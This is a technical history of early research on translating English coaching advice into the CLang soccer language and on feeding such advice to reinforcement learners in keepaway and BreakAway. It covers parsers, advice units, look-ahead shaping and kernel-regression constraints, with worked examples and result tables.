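SILT correctly translated 37.6% of new sentences (its recall), measured by ten-fold cross-validation, the procedure used earlier for the gene data. Kuhlmann and colleagues report this figure as "about a third". Of the translations SILT completed, 91.1% were correct (its precision), so when it failed, it usually produced no complete translation.

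### The successors

*Learning to Transform Natural to Formal Languages* (Kate, Wong and Mooney, 2005) presented the published version of SILT in two forms. One matched patterns in the words, and the other matched patterns in grammatical trees from an existing parser. The next few systems kept the task and the corpus but replaced SILT's all-or-nothing patterns with probabilities.

Ge and Mooney (2005) introduced SCISSOR in *A Statistical Semantic Parser that Integrates Syntax and Semantics*. It builds a single tree that shows both the grammar and the meaning of a sentence, so that each can help to settle the other. In "our player 2 has the ball", it labels "our player 2" as both a noun phrase and a player, and "has the ball" as both a verb phrase and a *bowner*. To train it, people had to correct and label such a tree for every sentence. In Ge and Mooney's learning curves, SCISSOR had higher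 precision and recall than both forms of SILT on the soccer corpus, and Mooney found it especially good on long sentences.

WASP needs only the sentence pairs. Wong and Mooney (2006), in *Learning for Semantic Parsing with Statistical Machine Translation*, treated CLang as a foreign language and used software that matches corresponding words in two languages. They matched the English words with CLang's grammar rules instead of its symbols, because a bracket has no English equivalent and the symbol *pt* has three meanings. WASP then compares whole translations and picks the most probable, so one poor local match is less likely to ruin a sentence. Its recall was better than SILT's with the same training data.

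KRISP (Kate and Mooney, 2006) trains a classifier for each grammar rule instead of using a list of patterns. The classifier estimates how likely a phrase is to express the rule, based on the word sequences the phrase shares with the training examples. KRISP then looks for the combination of phrases with the highest total probability. It tolerates errors well because a phrase doesn't have to match anything exactly. When the group added simulated speech-recognition mistakes to the soccer sentences, KRISP's accuracy fell more slowly than that of the other systems.

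In *A Generative Model for Parsing Natural Language to Meaning Representations*, Lu, Ng and colleagues (2008) modelled how a sentence and its formal meaning are generated together, and used a second model to rerank the best candidates. They claimed state-of-the-art results on two public corpora.

Ge and Mooney (2009), in *Learning a Compositional Semantic Parser using an Existing Syntactic Parser*, then removed the need for hand-labelled meaning trees by taking the structure from an ordinary grammatical parser. They tested their system with three kinds of grammatical trees: those from a parser trained on newspaper text, those from the same parser with 20 soccer sentences added to its training, and correct trees. The table compares their results with those they list for WASP and those of the early SILT. The counts are calculated from the percentages, for 300 sentences.

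| System | Precision | Recall | Correct | Wrong | No complete translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILT, April 2004 | 91.1% | 37.6% | 113 | 11 | 176 |
| WASP | 88.9% | 61.9% | 186 | 23 | 91 |
| 2009 system, newspaper parser | 87.0% | 67.0% | 201 | 30 | 69 |
| 2009 system, 20 soccer sentences added | 85.4% | 70.0% | 210 | 36 | 54 |
| 2009 system, correct grammar trees | 84.7% | 74.0% | 222 | 40 | 38 |

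SILT's figures come from the version of the corpus with shorter sentences, so they are only roughly comparable with the other systems' figures. Still, recall nearly doubled in five years, a large gain for such a small corpus. The number of wrong translations also more than tripled, because the later systems attempted far more sentences.

### When a translation loses a "not"

Kate and colleagues point out that a wrong parse may make the players play worse by giving them incorrect advice, whereas a sentence that fails to parse only leaves them without that advice.

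Kuhlmann and Stone's slides include the advice "If no opponents are within 10m then hold". Its condition in CLang is `(not (ppos opp {0} (arc (pt our {1}) 0 10 0 360)))`, where *ppos* tests for players in a region and *arc* defines a circle of ten-metre radius around player 1. If a parser drops the *not*, the rule becomes advice to hold the ball whenever an opponent is within ten metres, when the player is most likely to lose it.

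Suppose the parser mistranslates advice to hold the ball when no opponent is near as advice to hold it when one is. Suppose also that, with an opponent near, holding is worth 4 and passing 5, and the learner has already estimated both correctly. The keepaway learner of 2004 added 2 to the value of an advised action, so holding now looks worth 6, and the player holds. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes seven updates to bring that total below 5, and the player gets the worse result each time. The learner also misses the intended help when no opponent is near, because the mistranslated rule doesn't apply then. If the parser had failed to produce a rule, the player would have kept passing under pressure.

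A reinforcement learner can use feedback to recover from a bad rule, but the competition's players had no such feedback during a match. The Texas player treated advice as a bonus to an action's score and could override it only if another action looked good enough.

The effects of wrong player numbers vary more. If a parser swaps the two players in the earlier example's directive, the rule calls for player 10 to pass to player 2 while player 2 has the ball. Player 10 has nothing to pass, so the advice has no effect. If the parser swaps the numbers throughout the rule, player 10 passes the ball back to player 2, which is the reverse of what the coach wanted.

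Neither score reliably separates serious errors from harmless differences. Kate and colleagues also gave credit for partly correct translations by counting the matching nodes in the parse trees, and SILT's precision on this measure was 98.4%. But the rule against passing to the goalie has about nine nodes, and changing *dont* to *do* alters only one of them, so a translation that orders everyone to pass to the goalie would still score about 89%. The strict measure has the opposite fault, because it can reject harmless differences. Kuhlmann and colleagues, for example, express "no opponents" by requiring a count of exactly zero, and a strict match would treat this as different from a version that uses *not*.

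The system in the last row of the table produces 36 more correct translations than WASP but also 17 more wrong ones, so it isn't obviously the best translator for a coach. If a wrong rule does more than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good, WASP would be the better choice. A system that estimates probabilities could also withhold its least certain translations. For ambiguous database questions, Mooney suggests that the system could paraphrase the possible meanings in English and ask the user to pick one. His group had already built a reversed version of WASP that could write such paraphrases. The same approach would suit advice well, since a coach would immediately notice a missing "not".

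### Did a parser ever advise a learner?

None of the papers discussed here reports an experiment in which a reinforcement learner used advice that one of these parsers had translated from a person's English. Kuhlmann and colleagues present the translator and the learner as complementary components and test them separately. The advice in their keepaway experiments was four ideas the researchers had while watching the players, and the learner received them as CLang rules. In the talk that accompanied the paper, they listed learning to map English to CLang as future work. Kuhlmann and Stone's slides also list "translate NL to CLang" (NL is natural language) as remaining work.

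Later descriptions are easy to misread on this point. Wong and Mooney list advice taking among the existing practical applications of semantic parsing, citing the 2004 paper. Mooney's review describes the parsers as part of a project on reinforcement learners "that can accept advice stated in natural language", citing the same paper. UT Austin's *Publications* page describes the coaching language more carefully, as intended "for use in advice-taking learners".

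The group could also have run a simpler test, with no learner involved, by sending the translated rules to existing players that understood CLang and counting goals. It did something comparable with the geography questions, where it marked a translation correct if the translation retrieved the right answer from the database. For soccer, it only compared the output with the original CLang. That measures how well a program can recover a formal statement from a paraphrase of it, which is an easier and rather different problem from understanding a coach.

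Connecting the parsers to a keepaway learner would probably have required collecting new sentences about keepaway, preferably from people who hadn't seen the CLang first. The parsers had learned from 300 examples of advice for full teams, with numbered players and regions of a whole field, while in keepaway three players keep the ball from two in a small square. A user's advice about when to hold the ball might have used words that rarely or never occurred in those examples.

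## Advice for soccer agents learning keepaway, 2004

While Mooney's group worked on translating English into CLang, the other half of the Texas project studied what a learner could do with advice already in CLang. Kuhlmann and colleagues used keepaway, a small game that Stone and Sutton (2001) had introduced in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning toward RoboCup Soccer* as a manageable part of simulated soccer. Reinforcement learners could already play it fairly well without help, which provided a baseline for the advised players.

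### Three keepers and two takers

Three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a 20-metre by 20-metre field. The takers start in the bottom left corner and the keepers in the other three, with the ball beside the keeper in the top left. An episode ends when a taker wins the ball or the ball leaves the field.

Only the keepers learn, and only the keeper with the ball has a choice. It can hold the ball or pass to the nearer or farther teammate. These actions are ready-made skills from an earlier RoboCup team, so the learner doesn't have to learn how to kick. A hold normally lasts a tenth of a second, after which the keeper chooses again, while a pass takes longer. The keepers without the ball follow a fixed routine in which whoever can reach a loose ball first goes to it and the others move into open space. Both takers run at the ball.

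The state consists of 13 measurements:

- the distance of each of the five players from the centre of the field
- the distances from the keeper with the ball to each of the other four players
- each teammate's distance from the nearest taker
- for each possible pass, the smallest angle between the line to the teammate and the line to a taker

The learner labels the players by their distance from the ball holder, so "pass to the nearer teammate" is the same action whichever player is nearer. This avoids some of the duplication that RATLE's compass directions caused.

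*Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) describes the learner in detail. The keepers receive one point of reward for every tenth of a second they keep the ball, with no discounting. A Q-value is therefore a forecast of how much longer the episode will last, and a Q-value of 100 means ten more seconds. The learning method is Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that can also pass credit back to earlier actions. λ sets how much credit those actions get. It made little difference here, so Stone and colleagues mostly left it at 0, which gives ordinary Sarsa. Each keeper learns its own Q-values from its own experience, and the keepers cannot share what they learn.

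The function approximator uses tile coding. It divides the range of each measurement into intervals called tiles, about 3 metres wide for distances and 10 degrees for angles, and stores a weight for each tile and action. The learner uses 32 overlapping sets of tiles, each shifted by a thirty-second of a tile, because with a single set, distances of 8.9 and 9.1 metres would share no weights if a border fell at 9 metres. Each measurement falls into one tile per set, so the 13 measurements activate 13 × 32 = 416 tiles, and the value of an action is the sum of its weights for those tiles. Two distances one metre apart share about two thirds of their tiles, so most of what the learner learns about one carries over to the other.

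Without advice, and with players that could see in all directions, this learner kept the ball for around 15 seconds on average. Keepers that acted at random kept it for 5.5 seconds, keepers that always held the ball for 4.8, and keepers that followed a simple hand-written strategy for 5.6. The learner outperformed all three within hundreds of episodes.

### The advice unit

Before the experiments, Kuhlmann and Stone considered adding advice to this learner either by raising the weights of the tiles that matched the advice or by attaching a KBANN-style network. The 2004 paper uses a simpler method, which leaves the tiles unchanged and adds a second component, the advice unit, beside them.

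The advice unit holds the CLang rules. Each time a keeper has to choose, the unit checks the condition of every rule against the current state. If a rule's condition holds, the rule "fires", and the unit adds 2.0 to the value of the advised action, or subtracts 2.0 if the advice is against it. If no rule fires, it adds nothing. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + A(s, a)

where C is the value from the tile coding and A is the output of the advice unit. Training changes only C.

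The rule for holding the ball applies when no opponent is within 8 metres of the player. Its condition is `(ppos opp {0} 0 0 (arc (pt self) 0 8 0 360))`, where the two zeros after `{0}` are the minimum and maximum number of opponents allowed inside the *arc*, here a full circle around the player. The directive, `(do our {0} (hold))`, advises every keeper to hold the ball.

A bonus of two points is small, but it can determine whether a keeper holds the ball or passes. A keeper that holds the ball can still pass a tenth of a second later, so the two actions often have nearly the same value. In the units of the 2005 paper, two points equals a fifth of a second, while the forecasts are ten seconds or more. The 2004 paper describes the reward per time step only as constant and positive, so its scale may have been different.

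### Unlearning a rule, in numbers

Suppose the nearest taker is 8.3 metres away and about to come within 8 metres. The hold rule fires, but in this position passing at once is worth 50 points and holding only 49, perhaps because the takers are about to block the pass. Suppose too that the tile coding already estimates both values correctly, along with the value of the next moment, when the rule no longer fires.

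The bonus raises the value of holding to 51, so the keeper holds. It then learns that holding was worth 49, which gives an error of −2. Stone and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.125, so one update lowers C by an eighth of the error, or 0.25.

| Updates after a hold | C for holding | Advice | Total for holding | Total for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.00 | +2 | 51.00 | 50 |
| 1 | 48.75 | +2 | 50.75 | 50 |
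| 3 | 48.34 | +2 | 50.34 | 50 |
| 6 | 47.90 | +2 | 49.90 | 50 |
| Many | 47.00 | +2 | 49.00 | 50 |

After six updates, the keeper passes. As in RATLE, the correction then nearly stops, because the keeper explores in only 1% of its choices. The rule still fires and adds its 2 points, but the tile coding has learned to undervalue holding by about the same amount.

If the adviser notices the mistake and deletes the rule, the learner's estimate for holding drops to between 47 and 47.9, below its true value of 49. The learner then has to unlearn its correction. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes the 2004 system as coping with bad advice by learning biased values that negate it. The paper proposes a different method, in which a person can overwrite old advice with new advice that contradicts it.

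The correction is also slower when the taker is further away. At 12 metres, the keeper can hold many times before the taker reaches the circle. The target for each hold includes the value of the next hold, which contains the same 2-point bonus, so at first the learner computes no error. The correction has to start at the edge of the circle and spread outwards, much as in RATLE's loops. The overlapping tiles speed this up, since a correction at 8.3 metres also lowers the value of holding at 9 or 10.

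### Where the tiles do not fit the rule

To cancel a bad rule exactly, the tile coding has to subtract 2 wherever the rule fires and nothing anywhere else. It can nearly do this for the hold rule, which depends only on the distance to the nearest taker. That distance is one of the 13 measurements, and the 32 shifted sets of tiles place a border about every 9 centimetres. With enough experience on both sides of the 8-metre boundary, the learner could produce an almost perfect step there.

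This takes a while because each update is spread over all 416 active tiles, and only 32 of them encode the distance to that taker. Those 32 tiles receive about 0.02 of the first correction of 0.25. The other 0.23 goes to tiles for the other twelve measurements, which lowers the value of holding in any state that shares them, including some in which a taker is very close and the rule doesn't fire. The agent has to correct those values through experience in those states.

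For some rules, no amount of experience can fully correct bad advice. Another rule in the experiments divides the field into four quadrants and favours a pass to a teammate in a different quadrant with no opponents in it. But the learner can't work out which quadrant a player is in from its 13 measurements. If all five players moved an eighth of a turn around the centre, two keepers in different quadrants could end up in the same one, but every distance and angle would stay the same, so the tile coding would give both arrangements the same value. If the advice is worthless and the rule fires in half of the arrangements that look alike, the best C can do is subtract 1 in all of them. The learner then permanently overvalues the pass by 1 point when the rule fires and undervalues it by 1 point when it doesn't.

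The same mismatch can help when the advice is good. Kuhlmann and colleagues see the ability to use different features in the advice unit and the tile coding as a strength of the design. A rule about quadrants gives the learner information it could not get from its own measurements. Wiewiora had raised this possibility for potentials the year before.

### The same update as look-ahead advice

The advice unit adds a bonus to the Q-values and has exactly the same effect as look-ahead advice, a method from *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003). Look-ahead advice uses a potential for each state-action pair to produce an extra reward, while the advice unit has no explicit shaping reward. Kuhlmann and colleagues don't cite that work or give the following derivation, which takes only a few lines.

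Sarsa computes its error from the reward r, the value of the next action and the value of the present one. There is no discounting in keepaway, so

error = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Replacing each Q by C + A and collecting the advice terms gives

error = [ r + A(s′, a′) − A(s, a) ] + C(s′, a′) − C(s, a)

This is the error of an ordinary Sarsa learner whose values are C and whose reward is the part in square brackets. The addition to the reward, A(s′, a′) − A(s, a), is look-ahead advice with A as the potential. With a discount factor, γ multiplies the primed terms and the result is the same. Both learners then change the same tile weights by the same amount. They also choose actions the same way, because a learner with look-ahead advice picks the action with the largest sum of Q-value and potential, here C + A. When an episode ends, the keepaway learner sets the value of what follows to zero,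 which corresponds to giving every final state a potential of zero.

The advice unit therefore has the same guarantee as that method. If the learner stored its values in a table instead of tiles, even a bad rule would not change the best policy.

Later work at Texas also added a term to the Q-value, but derived it from human feedback instead of rules. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of using a model of a human trainer's approval, learned from the trainer's positive and negative signals. One method adds a fixed multiple of the model's prediction to the Q-value both for choosing actions and for updates, as the advice unit does. Another adds the prediction only when choosing actions and reduces its weight after every episode, much as policy invariant explicit shaping did ten years later.

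### Four rules and what they did

Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote the four rules in CLang, not in English, and did not tune them for performance. They wrote the hold rule, for example, after noticing that keepers early in training passed more often than they probably should.

| Rule | Condition | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No taker is within 8 metres | Hold the ball | Consistently better than no advice, but no faster |
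| Quadrant | A teammate is in another quadrant, and no taker is in that quadrant | Pass to that teammate | Better, but no faster |
| Lane | No taker is in a triangle that widens from the passer to the teammate | Pass to that teammate | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Edge | Both players are in the same 5-metre strip along a side | Do not pass to that teammate | No consistent benefit |

For each rule, five teams trained with the advice from different random starting weights and were compared with five teams that had no advice. All three keepers on an advised team had the rule from start to finish, for up to about 30 hours of play. Each team's learning curve shows the average length of its last 1,000 episodes. With the hold rule, the advised teams' curves ran above the others. With the edge rule, only one advised team seemed to benefit.

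The paper compares only five advised teams with five unadvised ones, and it gives neither averages nor significance tests. Even with so few teams, if all five advised teams finished above all five unadvised ones, the chance of that happening by luck would be only 1 in 252. The paper's word "consistently" suggests something like that for the hold rule. With the edge rule, only one team of the five did well, which could easily be luck.

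The researchers expected advice to speed up learning and were surprised that the hold rule didn't. Averaging in the graphs may be part of the reason. Early episodes last about 6 seconds, so the first 1,000 take around 100 minutes, and an average over 1,000 episodes would obscure any head start shorter than that. Stone and colleagues also observed that unadvised keepers quickly learn roughly how long to hold the ball, and only later refine when and to whom they pass, so the hold rule may have covered something the keepers would soon have learned without it.

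The lasting improvement is harder to explain, because the hold rule uses a distance that the learner already measures. An unadvised learner could in principle have reached the same policy. Perhaps the improvement lasts because three keepers learn at once. The value of a pass depends on what the receiver does next, so the keepers may adapt to one another's habits. A team that starts out patient may then settle into different habits from a team that starts out passing too much.

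*Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011) supports this, although its learners were takers rather than keepers and played on larger fields. Devlin and colleagues gave the takers advice through potentials for state-action pairs, which encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark the keepers. They also tried a potential over states that encouraged the takers to spread out. Averaged over at least 25 runs of each kind, the advised takers settled into stable play sooner than unadvised ones, and in games of four keepers against three takers they also ended up playing better. In theory, shaping can change only the speed of learning when there is a single learner, but Devlin and colleagues point out that with several learners it can change which of several stable combinations of policies the team reaches. Misleading advice could therefore lead the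 team to a worse combination.

The advice may also have made up for a weak learner, since tile coding was not the best method for this game. In *Learning RoboCup-Keepaway with Kernels*, Jung and Polani reported preliminary results that clearly beat the best tile-coding results, using a different function approximator and no advice of this kind. Such comparisons became easier after Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues released the game as a benchmark in *Keepaway Soccer*, with tools for people who knew nothing about RoboCup.

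The edge rule sounds as sensible as the others, since noise in the simulator makes passes along the boundary likely to run out of play, which ends the episode. But strips 5 metres wide along all four sides of a 20-metre square cover three quarters of it. If each strip runs the full length of its side, the rule also applies at the start of every episode. The keeper in the top left corner shares the top strip with the teammate in the top right, so the rule counts against that pass and leaves only the longer diagonal one to the bottom right. A narrower strip might have worked better, though this is guesswork, since Kuhlmann and colleagues offer no explanation. If so, the mistake is one that people make when they think in words like "along the edge" but have to choose a number to write the rule in a formal language.

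The paper argues that the learner can unlearn advice by adjusting its own values, and the arithmetic above supports this. The experiments didn't test it, since none of the four rules was deliberately bad. In the accompanying talk, Kuhlmann and colleagues listed unlearning bad advice as a future enhancement, along with faster learning and gains that add up when the learner receives several rules.

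### When two rules fire at once

Kuhlmann and colleagues ran several experiments with two or more rules active. The teams typically did better than with no advice but worse than when given the same rules individually. Maclin's thesis on RATLE, by contrast, had reported that further advice brought further gains.

The explanation they suggest is that rules for different actions can cancel. The opening position of keepaway is a good example. The takers are about 20 metres from the ball, so the hold rule fires. Each teammate has a quadrant without takers, so the quadrant rule fires for both passes. The advice unit then adds the following amounts:

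| Action | Hold rule alone | Quadrant rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Pass to the nearer teammate | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Pass to the farther teammate | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Each rule alone gives an untrained keeper a clear preference, but together the rules raise all three values equally. The keeper chooses based only on the differences between the values, so it acts as it would have without advice.

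Adding the lane rule doesn't help. Both lanes are presumably open at the start, so if bonuses for the same action add up, as the description of the unit implies, each pass gets +4 and holding gets +2. The keeper then passes immediately, which the hold rule was meant to prevent. The two passing rules overlap heavily because a teammate in an empty quadrant usually has an open lane too, so the unit adds two bonuses for nearly the same reason.

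A human coach who gave both pieces of advice would mean that a player should hold the ball until a taker comes close, then pass to whoever is free. An adviser can write this in CLang by adding "and a taker is within 8 metres" to the passing rules, which removes the conflict with the hold rule. But the adviser then has to remember every earlier rule when writing a new one, which McCarthy had hoped to spare instructors. Different bonuses for different rules would also settle conflicts, but choosing their sizes raises the same problem as choosing RATLE's link weights. Otherwise the learner has to use its tile coding to resolve the conflict through experience, and advice is supposed to reduce the experience it needs.

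### Eyes in the back of the head

The simulator normally lets a player see only a 90-degree cone in front of it. Kuhlmann and colleagues widened the view to 360 degrees for these experiments so the advice unit could always evaluate its conditions correctly.

Limited vision matters more for rules than for the learner, which could cope with it. Stone and colleagues trained unadvised keepers with normal vision, and their episodes averaged 9.6 to 11.1 seconds, compared with around 15 with full vision. The players remembered where they had last seen each object and multiplied their confidence in that position by 0.99 at every step without new information. They treated the position as unreliable once confidence fell below a half, which takes about seven seconds. A taker can cross most of a 20-metre field in that time. A keeper using these memories could register no opponent within 8 metres, collect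 the bonus for holding, and lose the ball to a taker behind it. The learner could then reduce the value of holding, but the rule would be right in some of those states and wrong in others that look the same to the keeper.

Kuhlmann and colleagues next planned to go back to changing the tile weights directly, make the learner explore advised actions more often, and try the knowledge-based support vector machines that Shavlik had helped develop in Wisconsin.

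## Advice as constraints on kernel regression, and advice written by machines, 2005 to 2009

In the Wisconsin method, the learner fits its Q-values to its experience by regression, and the advice constrains which formulas it chooses. The method penalizes formulas that contradict the advice rather than adding a bonus to any action, so the learner departs from the advice only when its experience outweighs the penalty.

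Mangasarian, Shavlik and Wild (2004), in *Knowledge-Based Kernel Approximation*, worked out the mathematics for approximating functions in general. Starting in 2005, Shavlik, Lisa Torrey and Trevor Walker in Wisconsin and Richard Maclin, by then in Duluth, Minnesota, applied it to simulated soccer.

### Fitting Q-values with a linear program

This learner plays a batch of games and then refits its formulas from scratch, whereas RATLE and the keepaway learner of 2004 changed their weights a little after every step. Each action has its own formula, Q(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of state features, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant.

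To fit the formula for passing, the learner collects states in which it passed and puts them in the rows of a table A. A second list, y, holds the target value for each state, computed as in Sarsa from the reward and the current estimate for the next step. The learner then looks for the w, b and s that minimise

‖w‖₁ + ν|b| + C‖s‖₁

subject to −s ≤ Aw + b − y ≤ s

The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. The list s has one entry per example, which must be at least as large as the formula's error on that example, so the last term penalises errors. The first two terms penalise large weights and a large constant, which keeps the formula simple. The researchers choose C and ν to set the balance between these penalties. Every term is linear or an absolute value, so this is a linear program, which commercial software solves routinely.

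The 2004 version could also fit curves by replacing w·x with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. In the soccer experiments, the researchers kept the linear formula and gave it tile features as well as the raw measurements, much as the earlier keepaway learner had used tiles. These experiments therefore made no real use of the kernel in the name "knowledge-based kernel regression".

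### Turning a rule into a few inequalities

A piece of advice has the form

if Bx ≤ d, then Q(x) ≥ h·x + β

Each row of B, with its entry in d, is one condition. For example, "the distance is at least 8" becomes −distance ≤ −8. The adviser also supplies h and β, which set a minimum Q-value that can vary with the features.

The difficulty is that infinitely many states can meet the conditions, while a linear program needs a finite list of constraints. Mangasarian and colleagues solve this with a list u of extra unknowns, one for each condition. The formula obeys the advice everywhere if some u ≥ 0 satisfies

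Bᵀu + w − h = 0 and −d·u + b − β ≥ 0

The proof takes two lines. For any state x with Bx ≤ d,

w·x + b = h·x − u·(Bx) + b, because w = h − Bᵀu

≥ h·x − u·d + b ≥ h·x + β, because u ≥ 0 and Bx ≤ d, and then by the second condition.

Mangasarian and colleagues also prove the converse, using a standard theorem about systems of inequalities. If at least one state meets the conditions and the formula obeys the advice in all such states, then a suitable u exists, so the translation doesn't exclude any formula that obeys the advice.

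For example, let the only feature, x, be the distance in metres to the nearest taker in keepaway, and suppose holding the ball is worth 10 seconds on average. The advice is that when the taker is at least 8 metres away, holding is worth at least the average plus one second for each metre beyond 8. In symbols, if −x ≤ −8, then Q(x) ≥ x + 2, so B = −1, d = −8, h = 1 and β = 2.

The first condition becomes −u + w − 1 = 0, so u = w − 1. Since u can't be negative, w must be at least 1. The second becomes 8(w − 1) + b − 2 ≥ 0, or 8w + b ≥ 10. So the line must reach at least 10 at a distance of 8 metres and rise by at least one second per metre after that. These two inequalities cover every distance of 8 metres or more.

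### Distances that never occur

Because the constraints cover every distance to infinity, they can reject a line for violating the advice at distances that never occur. For example, the line Q(x) = 0.5x + 20 is far above the advised minimum at 8 metres and drops below it only after 36 metres, which is farther apart than any two players on the keepaway field can be.

Features that the advice doesn't mention cause a worse problem. Each has only zeros in its column of B and a zero in h, so the first condition forces its weight to be zero. A keepaway state had 13 measurements plus 32 tiles for each, or 429 features. A rule about one distance would have forced nearly all the other weights in the formula for holding the ball to be zero.

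When the group applied the method to keepaway in 2005, they added the legal range of every feature to the conditions of each rule, so that the constraints had to hold only for states that can occur. They also had to state which tiles are possible when a rule applies. For example, a distance above 10 metres rules out a tile that covers 0 to 5. A program can generate all of these additions, so the adviser never sees them.

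### How experience overrules the advice

So far the advice is absolute. To soften it, Mangasarian and colleagues allow both conditions to fail by some amount, at a price. The list z measures how far Bᵀu + w − h is from zero, and the number ζ (zeta) measures how far the second condition falls short. The quantity to be minimised becomes

‖w‖₁ + ν|b| + C‖s‖₁ + μ₁‖z‖₁ + μ₂ζ

In keepaway, the researchers set C to 100 divided by the number of examples, which gives the average error a weight of 100, and set μ₁ to 10 and μ₂ to 100.

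Suppose that all the learner's examples come from states with the nearest taker 8 metres away, and that each has a target of 12 seconds. Every line through that point fits equally well. Ignoring the details about b and the legal ranges, a flat line violates the slope rule by 1 and incurs a penalty of 10. A line with slope 1 incurs a penalty of only 1, for its weight. The learner therefore adopts the advised slope for distances it has never experienced.

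Later the learner collects equal numbers of examples at 4, 8 and 12 metres, again all with a target of 12. The line with slope 1 is now wrong by 4 seconds at 4 and 12 metres, so its average error is 2.67 and its penalty is 267. The flat line's penalty is still 10, so the learner switches to it. The advice has most influence where the learner has no data, which seems right.

A constraint that the formula already satisfies changes nothing. This is an advantage over the advice unit, which added 2 points whenever a rule fired, even if the tile coding had already learned the rule's advice. When two rules recommend the same pass for nearly the same reason, their effects don't add together either, because one sufficiently high Q-value satisfies both.

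The 2004 study tested the method on known mathematical functions. In one test, the learner had to approximate a curve with a peak of height 1 at zero, using 52 noisy points away from the peak and three points at the peak, two of which were deliberately false. The average error was 0.31 without advice and 0.09 with the advice that the curve is at least 0.90 near zero. The researchers chose the settings for each version by searching for the lowest average error, so these results show how the method performs when well tuned.

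### Two rules for keepaway

The keepaway experiments of 2005 used two rules adapted from those of Kuhlmann and colleagues. The first was the example above, with the learner supplying the average from its training data. Under the second, a pass to the nearest teammate was worth 0.1 seconds more than average for each degree of the passing lane's width, up to 6 seconds, if a taker was closing in, the teammate was farther away than the takers, and the lane was at least 45 degrees wide.

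The three keepers pooled their experience into a single set of formulas. Over ten runs of 2,500 games each, keepers with the advice held the ball longer than keepers without it, and the difference at the end was significant (p < 0.01). The researchers plotted the times but did not list them. Their players also behaved somewhat differently from those in the earlier keepaway studies, so the times are not comparable with those studies.

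They also gave their unadvised learner the fixed bonus from the 2004 advice unit, and it did not improve performance. This is a point in favour of constraints, though a bonus designed for one learner may have been the wrong size for another.

### Preferring one action to another

The passing rule shows what is wrong with this kind of advice. A coach may well know that a wide lane makes a pass safer, but not that each degree is worth a tenth of a second. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, therefore let the adviser compare two actions instead:

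IF the goal is at most 15 metres away AND the angle between the goal's centre and the goalie is at least 25 degrees, THEN PREFER Shoot TO Pass

The older version of this rule ended with "the Q-value of shooting is at least 1". In their game, a goal earned 2 and a missed shot earned 0, so the rule meant that at least half of such shots go in. An adviser would have to know the scoring and do this calculation. When the group later changed the reward for a goal to 1, the older rule would have meant that every such shot goes in, while the preference would have needed no change.

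The mathematics hardly changes. The advice now says that if Bx ≤ d, then the Q-value of the preferred action p exceeds that of the other action n by at least β. The difference between two linear formulas is itself linear, so the earlier proof applies to it, and the conditions become

wₚ − wₙ + Bᵀu = 0 and −d·u + bₚ − bₙ − β ≥ 0

If distance to the goal were the only feature, the 15-metre rule would require shooting to lead by at least β at 15 metres and the lead not to shrink as the player comes closer. The program has to fit the formulas for all actions together because the advice now links them. The margin β still has to be set, but any small positive number will do.

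Maclin and colleagues argue that preferences are more natural for people than Q-values, because preferences concern what to do and Q-values are an internal detail of the learner. This is convincing, but their experiments did not test it, since the researchers wrote all the advice themselves and already understood Q-values.

### Scoring goals in BreakAway

They tested preferences in a new game, BreakAway, in which attackers try to score. In the first version, two attackers faced a goalie. The attacker with the ball could pass, shoot, or move ahead, away, left or right. A game lasted at most 10 seconds. The reward was 2 for a goal, 0 for a missed shot, and −1 if the goalie took the ball, the ball went out or time ran out. Attackers that acted at random scored in less than 3% of games.

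One group of learners received a rule about the Q-value of each of the six actions. Another received preferences for two situations. The first was the shooting rule above, extended to prefer shooting to all five other actions. The second preferred passing to every other action when the player was more than 15 metres from the goal and had a teammate who was closer to the goal and at least 3 metres from the goalie. A third group received no advice.

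After 25,000 games, averaged over ten runs, the learners with preferences earned significantly more reward than either other group (p < 0.001 for both). The comparison doesn't isolate the form of the advice, because the two sets of rules also differed in content. For example, the six-rule version advised against moving left or right at certain angles, and the preferences contained no such advice. The settings did not favour the learners with preferences, however, because the researchers had tuned C only for the learner without advice and had not tuned the penalties for ignoring advice.

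The length of the advantage is surprising. Maclin and colleagues shrank the two advice penalties as training went on, by a factor of e for every 2,500 games. By the end they were about 22,000 times smaller than at the start, and the advice could hardly have influenced the fitting. It must have helped indirectly, probably because it had led the attackers into better games, which gave them better examples to learn from. (The learner drew half of its examples evenly from all its past games.)

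### Checking the advice at sample points

The extra unknowns made the linear program large and slow. They were also awkward to interpret, because when the data contradicted a rule, z and ζ in effect rotated and shifted the region where the rule applied, whereas a person might have wanted to shrink the region or allow a few exceptions.

Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues proposed a simpler approach in *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods* (2006). The program finds states in the learner's experience that meet a rule's conditions and requires the formula to satisfy the rule there. The formula may break the rule by a different amount in each state, and the program penalises the average violation. An exception therefore affects only the states where it occurs. If too few states match, the program generates random ones.

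This sacrifices the guarantee for all the states that the program didn't sample. In practice that seems to have cost little. The group tested both methods in BreakAway with three rules, each of which preferred one action to all the others:

- Move ahead when at least 15 metres from the centre of the goal.
- Pass when in the lower right of the field, if the teammate is well placed. This should draw the goalie to one side and leave the teammate a clear shot.
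- Shoot at the left of the goal from within 9.9 metres, if the goalie leaves enough room and the attacker is at a suitable angle to the goal.

The advice arrived after 100 games of random play, and each of the ten trials lasted 5,000 games. Learners using the sampling method scored significantly more often than learners without advice at all five checkpoints, from 1,000 to 5,000 games. Those using the older method did so at the first three. The sampling method used at most 100 states per rule and took about half as much computing time as the older method. Here, too, the gain persisted after the advice had lost nearly all its influence, since the penalties for violating it had shrunk by a factor of more than a hundred million after 2,000 games.
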